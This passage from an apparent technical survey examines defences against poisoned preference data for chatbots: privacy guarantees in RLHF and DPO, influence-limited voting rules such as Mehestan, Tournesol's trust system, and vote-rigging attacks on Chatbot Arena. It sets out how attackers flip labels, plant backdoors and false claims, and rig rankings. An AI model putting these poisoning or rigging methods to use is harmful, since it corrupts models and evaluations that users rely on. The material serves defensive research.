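Whether these guarantees limit poisoning depends on which datasets they compare. The guarantees for AUP-RLHF and PrivDPO compare datasets with the same prompts and answers but different preference labels. They directly limit the damage from a dishonest annotator who receives a fixed set of comparisons and marks the worse answers as better, because without the attack the service would have the same text with honest labels.

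The limit still depends on how many of an annotator's labels the privacy guarantee covers. AUP-RLHF's guarantee covers all of them together, while PrivDPO's covers one label at a time. If an annotator flips 50 labels at ε = 1, PrivDPO guarantees only that no outcome becomes more than e^50 times as likely, which is too loose to be useful. Its noise also leaves the average effect of each poisoned label unchanged, so repeated poisoned labels still add up.

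A malicious chatbot user can also write new prompts, as in the upvote attack. A guarantee about labels limits only how much the poisoned model can differ from one trained with different labels on the attacker's prompts. It doesn't limit the difference from a clean model, because without the attack those prompts wouldn't be in the dataset. The guarantee could still help if the prompts were harmless when honestly labelled, but that isn't safe to assume.

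Before DPO, PrivDPO trains the model to write both the preferred and the rejected answer to every prompt. This stage reveals nothing about anyone's preferences, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But if an attacker's prompt has led the chatbot to make a false claim, this stage teaches the model to repeat it, whichever answer the attacker chose.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Flipped labels on fixed prompts | Newly written prompts |
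|---|---|---|---|
| AUP-RLHF | All of one user's preferences | Covered, per user | Outside the stated guarantee |
| Private reward model | One whole record | Covered, per record | Covered, per record |
| PrivDPO | The preference in one record | Covered, per record | Not covered |
| Bandit with clipping by user | One user's reactions | Covered if they all fall in one batch | Doesn't apply, as users write no prompts |

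AUP-RLHF may protect against more than the table shows, because its privacy proof seems to hold however a user's average gradient changes, including through new prompts. Zhang and colleagues claim the guarantee only for labels, though. If the chatbot's later training used the attacker's prompts, the guarantee would cover only the reward model.

Removing outliers might also stop some attacks. An account that submits the same poisoned comparison 50 times would have an unusual average gradient, so the attacker would have to mix in ordinary comparisons to avoid removal. But with the settings of the summarisation experiment, the formula in the team's theorem makes τ larger than the greatest possible distance between two users, so no user would count as an outlier. A smaller τ could let an attacker halt training. If the honest users in a batch of 50 all agree, six accounts with very different gradients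 would bring the typical count below 80%, which would probably trigger the halt.

The private reward model's guarantee does cover new prompts, but it applies per record rather than per user, so it also needs a cap on how many records each user can contribute. At ε = 0.5, an attacker needs at least 13 records to raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.1% to 50%, and without a cap one account could supply them all.

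Using the reward model only to pick among an unmodified chatbot's answers limits the attacker even without privacy protection. If the chatbot gives the attacker's preferred answer with probability q, the probability that at least one of N candidates contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 32 candidates, this is about 97% when q is 10%, 28% when q is 1%, and 0.003% when q is one in a million. However many accounts the attacker has, a poisoned reward model can't select an answer that the chatbot never writes. It could still make the system recommend a brand of painkiller that the chatbot already mentions often. The limit disappears if the service uses the reward model to train the chatbot.

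None of the main experiments in these four papers measures resistance to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Riyazat and Ukwatta measure how much performance their methods lose by protecting privacy. Jiang and colleagues also test PrivDPO against an attack, but the attacker in their paper wants to discover a user's preference, not change the model's behaviour.

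## Voting rules that limit each voter's effect

Limiting an account's effect on a score is easier than limiting its effect on a trained model. When a service turns people's ratings of answers, films or videos into one score per item, the ratings work like votes. Most items get votes from only a tiny share of users, so an attacker can easily find some that nobody else has rated.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call the protection they want in this setting Lipschitz resilience. A voting rule has it, with limit L, if for every item a and every voter n

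|score of a with n's ratings − score of a without them| ≤ L.

Removing F attackers one at a time then changes any item's score by at most F × L, whatever their share of the voters. L is a sensitivity, much like the clipping limit C, and adding noise in proportion to it makes the scores differentially private. But L limits the change to each item's score separately, so one voter may change a thousand scores by L each.

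### Why the mean and the median fail

If an attacker is the only person to rate an item and gives it 10, the mean and the median are both 10. If unrated items start at 0, the attacker has moved the score by the full width of the scale.

Adding honest raters reduces one person's effect on the mean only if the scale is bounded. If 99 people rate an item 0 and the scale has no maximum, a hundredth person can raise the mean to 10 by rating it 1,000. The median does not depend on how extreme an outlying rating is, but one vote can still move it a long way when honest opinion is divided. If 1,000 people rate an item 0, another 1,000 rate it 10, and the service breaks ties by taking the lower value, one more rating of 10 moves the median from 0 to 10. Allouah and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no fixed limit L holds for the median, however many people vote.

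### The quadratically regularised median

Their replacement adds one term to the usual formula for the median. The score is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is voter n's rating and the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. Without the first term, this gives the ordinary median.

We can picture the formula as a balance of forces on the score. Each voter pulls the score towards their own rating with a force of 1, however far away that rating is, and a spring pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. If only F attackers rate an item, and all rate it 10, the forces balance when z/L = F, so the score is F × L until it reaches 10. With L = 0.02, one attacker produces a score of 0.02, 50 produce 1.0, and 500 produce 10.

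The proof of resilience uses the same reasoning. Removing a voter changes the total pull by at most 1, and the spring offsets that change within a distance of L.

The pull toward zero is just as strong for honest ratings, so items with few honest ratings also stay near zero. The table compares the two medians when L is 0.02.

| Who rated the item | Ordinary median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
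| 1 attacker, rating it 10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 50 attackers, rating it 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 honest users, rating it 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 honest users, rating it 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same 1,000, and 600 attackers rating it 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The same 1,000, and 900 attackers rating it 0 | 8 | 2.0 |

An item that deserves an 8 needs 400 honest raters to get it. Any honest raters beyond that help offset attackers, which is why the first 600 attackers in the table change nothing. In the last row, honest users are still the majority and the ordinary median follows them, but the regularised median drops to 2. Allouah and colleagues suspect that this kind of loss is unavoidable, and conjecture that no rule with Lipschitz resilience can always recover the view of a majority of active voters.

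### Harsh and generous raters

People also use rating scales differently, so an item's score may depend on who rated it. A service can correct for this by comparing users, but fake users can then distort the correction, which changes how honest users' ratings are adjusted. Allouah and colleagues therefore limit each voter's effect on the correction too.

One such rule is a clipped mean whose range depends on the number of voters, N. It first finds a centre, using the regularised median with L/4 in place of L. It then moves any value farther than LN/4 from the centre to the edge of that range, and averages the results. An extra voter can shift the centre by L/4, widen the range by L/4, and move the average by another L/2 with their own value, so their total effect is at most L. As more people vote, the range grows until it covers every value, and the rule then gives the ordinary mean. With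 L = 0.02 and values between −10 and 10, the theorem guarantees that the result is the ordinary mean when there are at least 4,000 voters.

The full algorithm, Mehestan, has four steps:

1. It rescales each voter's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. It compares each voter with everyone who rated some of the same items, and uses the clipped mean of these comparisons to choose a number by which to multiply the voter's ratings.
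3. It chooses a number to add to the ratings in the same way.
4. It takes the regularised median of the corrected ratings for each item.

The last three steps run with L/7, because a voter's effects on successive steps add up.

Suppose four items deserve scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter rates the first three −3, −2 and 0, and another rates the last three 0, 4 and 6. After the first step, the first voter's ratings are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second voter's are 0, 2/3 and 1. The voters now agree on the gap between the two items they both rated, but the first voter's ratings of those items are 1/3 higher. Raising all the second voter's ratings by 1/3 gives the four items scores of 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3. The gaps between these scores are in the same proportions as the gaps between the deserved scores.

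With only two voters, the limit L would hold this correction close to zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the true scores if the voters disagree only in how they use the scale, every two voters have at least two items in common that each of them rated differently, and each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

raters. For these four items and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but halving L doubles the number the theorem requires.

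The team tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Each honest voter rated about 8% of the items, while the attackers rated all of them and gave identical, randomly chosen scores. Setting L to 0.1 made the results more accurate under attack and only slightly less accurate when there were no attackers. With no limit, Mehestan did poorly under attack because the attackers could distort everyone's scale. When honest ratings were very scarce, a plain median of the rescaled ratings did better, probably because too few voters had items in common. Random scores are a fairly weak attack, since they don't promote anything in particular.

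### Tournesol and the shared allowance for untrusted accounts

An adapted version of Mehestan has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. The average video therefore appears in only about 11 comparisons.

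Tournesol sets L to 0.1 and converts each score x to a scale from −100 to 100 with the formula 100x/√(1 + x²). One user with a full vote can change a video's score by at most about 10 points. A video rated by only three such users can't score above 29, however good it is.

That limit alone wouldn't stop someone with many accounts, since 50 full votes could raise an unrated video's score to 98. Tournesol therefore gives accounts different amounts of trust. Users get full trust by confirming an email address at an organisation where one person can't easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization. They can also vouch for others, but one user's vouches add at most four times that user's trust to the whole network.

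Accounts with little or no trust share a limited amount of extra voting power on each video, at most two full votes plus 10% of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. If only fake accounts rate a video, they share two votes, whether there are 50 of them or 50,000, and can raise its score to about 20 at most. This is a much stronger defence than a limit per account, because the attacker gains nothing by buying more accounts.

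Honest newcomers have to share the same allowance, though. If 20 of them rate a video that no trusted user has rated, each has a tenth of a vote. If an attacker adds 1,980 fake accounts, each newcomer is left with a thousandth of a vote. The method also needs outside evidence of who is real. A chatbot company might use payment records for this, but people on free accounts would then have less say.

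### Earning influence with useful ratings

Under a fixed limit, an account with a thousand helpful ratings has no more influence on the next item than a new account. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a recommender system in which accounts earn influence. The system predicts how much a user will like an item and updates the prediction each time another user rates it. When the first user rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.

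Each account has an allowance equal to the net improvement it has made so far, plus a starting amount of c/n. The system shrinks the effect of the account's next rating so that the damage can't exceed this allowance. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, a new account can add at most 0.001 to the total error. If it uses up its allowance on a bad rating, it has no influence until the system is reset.

The proof is essentially addition. No account can ever do more than c/n of net damage, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total across all items. This limit holds however many honest raters there are, provided the attacker has no more than n accounts. With the same settings, a million fake accounts could do damage of 1,000.

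A service could prepare for more fake accounts by choosing a larger n, but honest newcomers would then also start with less influence. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 summary of their work, Resnick and Sami state that the information the system discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). To see why the growth might be so slow, suppose each useful rating doubled an account's allowance. An account would then need about ten ratings to get from 0.001 to 1, and about twenty to get from 0.000001 to 1.

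They also prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard about this much. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. A system can't distinguish a lucky guesser from a well-informed rater until both have rated many items, so limiting the guesser also means limiting the well-informed rater. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone.

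*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol for people deciding whether to deal with one another. It also limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for groups of honest users with incompatible tastes. This could matter for chatbots, whose users often disagree about what a good answer is.

Earned influence would be hard to use as a defence against poisoned chatbot feedback. The influence limiter counts net damage, so an attacker could rate hundreds of ordinary answers helpfully and then use the influence gained to promote one brand of painkiller. It also relies on honest users rating the same items later. If an attacker plants a backdoor and no honest user ever types the trigger, later ratings won't reveal the harm.

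### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks them to vote for the better one. It then scores each chatbot with the Bradley-Terry model. AUP-RLHF uses the same formula for preferences, but scores each answer separately.

To rig the ranking, an attacker first has to work out which chatbot wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues did this with over 95% accuracy for most chatbots by training a simple classifier on the words each one uses. Collecting the training data cost at most $440. They then simulated attacks using 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 users. Moving the lowest-ranked chatbot they considered up four places took 381 votes, and moving the fifth-placed one to first took 3,127.

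The attacker in these simulations voted only on pairs that seemed to include the target chatbot. Most pairs didn't, so the attacker had to view about 206,000 of them to cast those 3,127 votes. The effect of a per-account limit therefore depends on whether it counts votes or pairs viewed. The attacker would need 313 accounts if each could cast ten votes, but about 20,600 if each could view only ten pairs.

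Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also make use of pairs that don't include the target chatbot. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other chatbots can change the target's rank, for example by weakening a close rival. In their simulations, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average if the attacker used every pair, compared with four if the attacker used only pairs that included the target. The target rose at least five places even when it never appeared in a pair.

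They tested three defences:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** The site ignored a user's next 200 votes if the user had chosen the same option 100 times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker can avoid it by varying the votes.
- **Looking for unusual voters.** A statistical test compared each user's votes with normal voting. It caught some attackers, but when they cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
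- **Discarding surprising votes.** The site ignored a vote if the losing chatbot had been expected to win with a probability above 70%. The attack still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. This rule also throws away honest votes from people who saw a strong chatbot give a bad answer.

Neither team simulated a limit on votes per account, though Min and colleagues suggest that daily limits per IP address could stop the less efficient attack.

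More honest votes seem to make a leaderboard harder to manipulate. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of manipulated votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. In their dataset of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to raise many chatbots by two or three places. Planting a backdoor, by contrast, takes a near-constant number of samples. The difference is probably because every honest vote on a leaderboard affects the scores the attacker wants to change.

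Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack in which every vote can be sincere. The attacker asks questions only in a language that the target chatbot handles unusually well, then votes for the better answer. Adding questions in Hungarian raised one chatbot from 33rd place to 18th. A test for dishonest votes would miss this attack, but a service could limit it by giving each language a fixed weight.

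### How many forged votes a ranking can withstand

Limiting each voter's effect on a score doesn't limit their effect on a ranking, because a tiny change in score can reverse the order of two close competitors. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing 0.003% of votes can change the top of a leaderboard.

A service can instead publish how much manipulation each comparison can withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate this by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on chatbot A in every vote between A and B. Suppose each win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

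Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The gambler ends up with about $3.4 million. Each forged vote multiplies the money by at most 1.1, and dividing $3.4 million by 1.1 126 times over still leaves more than $20. The service can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that A is better unless attackers forged more than 126 of the votes. If attackers can change honest people's existing votes, each change can turn a factor of 0.9 into 1.1, so the limit falls from 126 to 60.

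The full method combines 14 bet sizes. On 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, it certified the order of clearly separated chatbots against about 2,000 forged votes. When applied to all pairs at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of forged votes it can certify against grows as honest votes come in. If A keeps winning 60% of the time, each new vote eventually adds close to 0.2 to that number.

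### From a score to a trained model

These voting rules work best when many people rate the same item, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user. If every answer is a separate item with one rater, the regularised median scores it 0.02 or −0.02. It shrinks honest and poisoned ratings equally, so it doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the influence. To benefit from the rule, a service would have to group answers into larger items, such as all answers that recommend a certain painkiller. That could work for a known product, but not for a backdoor whose trigger the service hasn't discovered.

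Small effects can also combine when a model learns from many scores. Suppose a service shows each answer to many users, and ten attackers all upvote the same 1,000 answers that recommend one brand. With L = 0.02, they raise each score by at most 0.2. If scores normally vary by about 1 between answers, nobody would notice a change of 0.2 in any one of them. But the average of 1,000 unrelated scores typically varies by only about 0.03, so a reward model trained on all of them could easily learn to prefer the brand. A per-item limit does not prevent this, because the attackers stay within it on every answer.

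If a count cap lets each account rate at most b answers, the regularised median limits the account's total effect on all the scores to b × L. With a cap of ten, the ten attackers could add 2 points in total instead of 200, and they would need 1,000 accounts to add 200. The same calculation doesn't work for Mehestan, because an account can slightly change the scores of items it never rated by affecting how the algorithm rescales other people's ratings.

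Even with a cap, a service can't choose how many attackers a model will withstand as precisely as it can for a score. Cutting L to a sixteenth means 16 times as many attackers must rate an otherwise unrated item to give it the same score. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed in fine-tuning by a much smaller factor.
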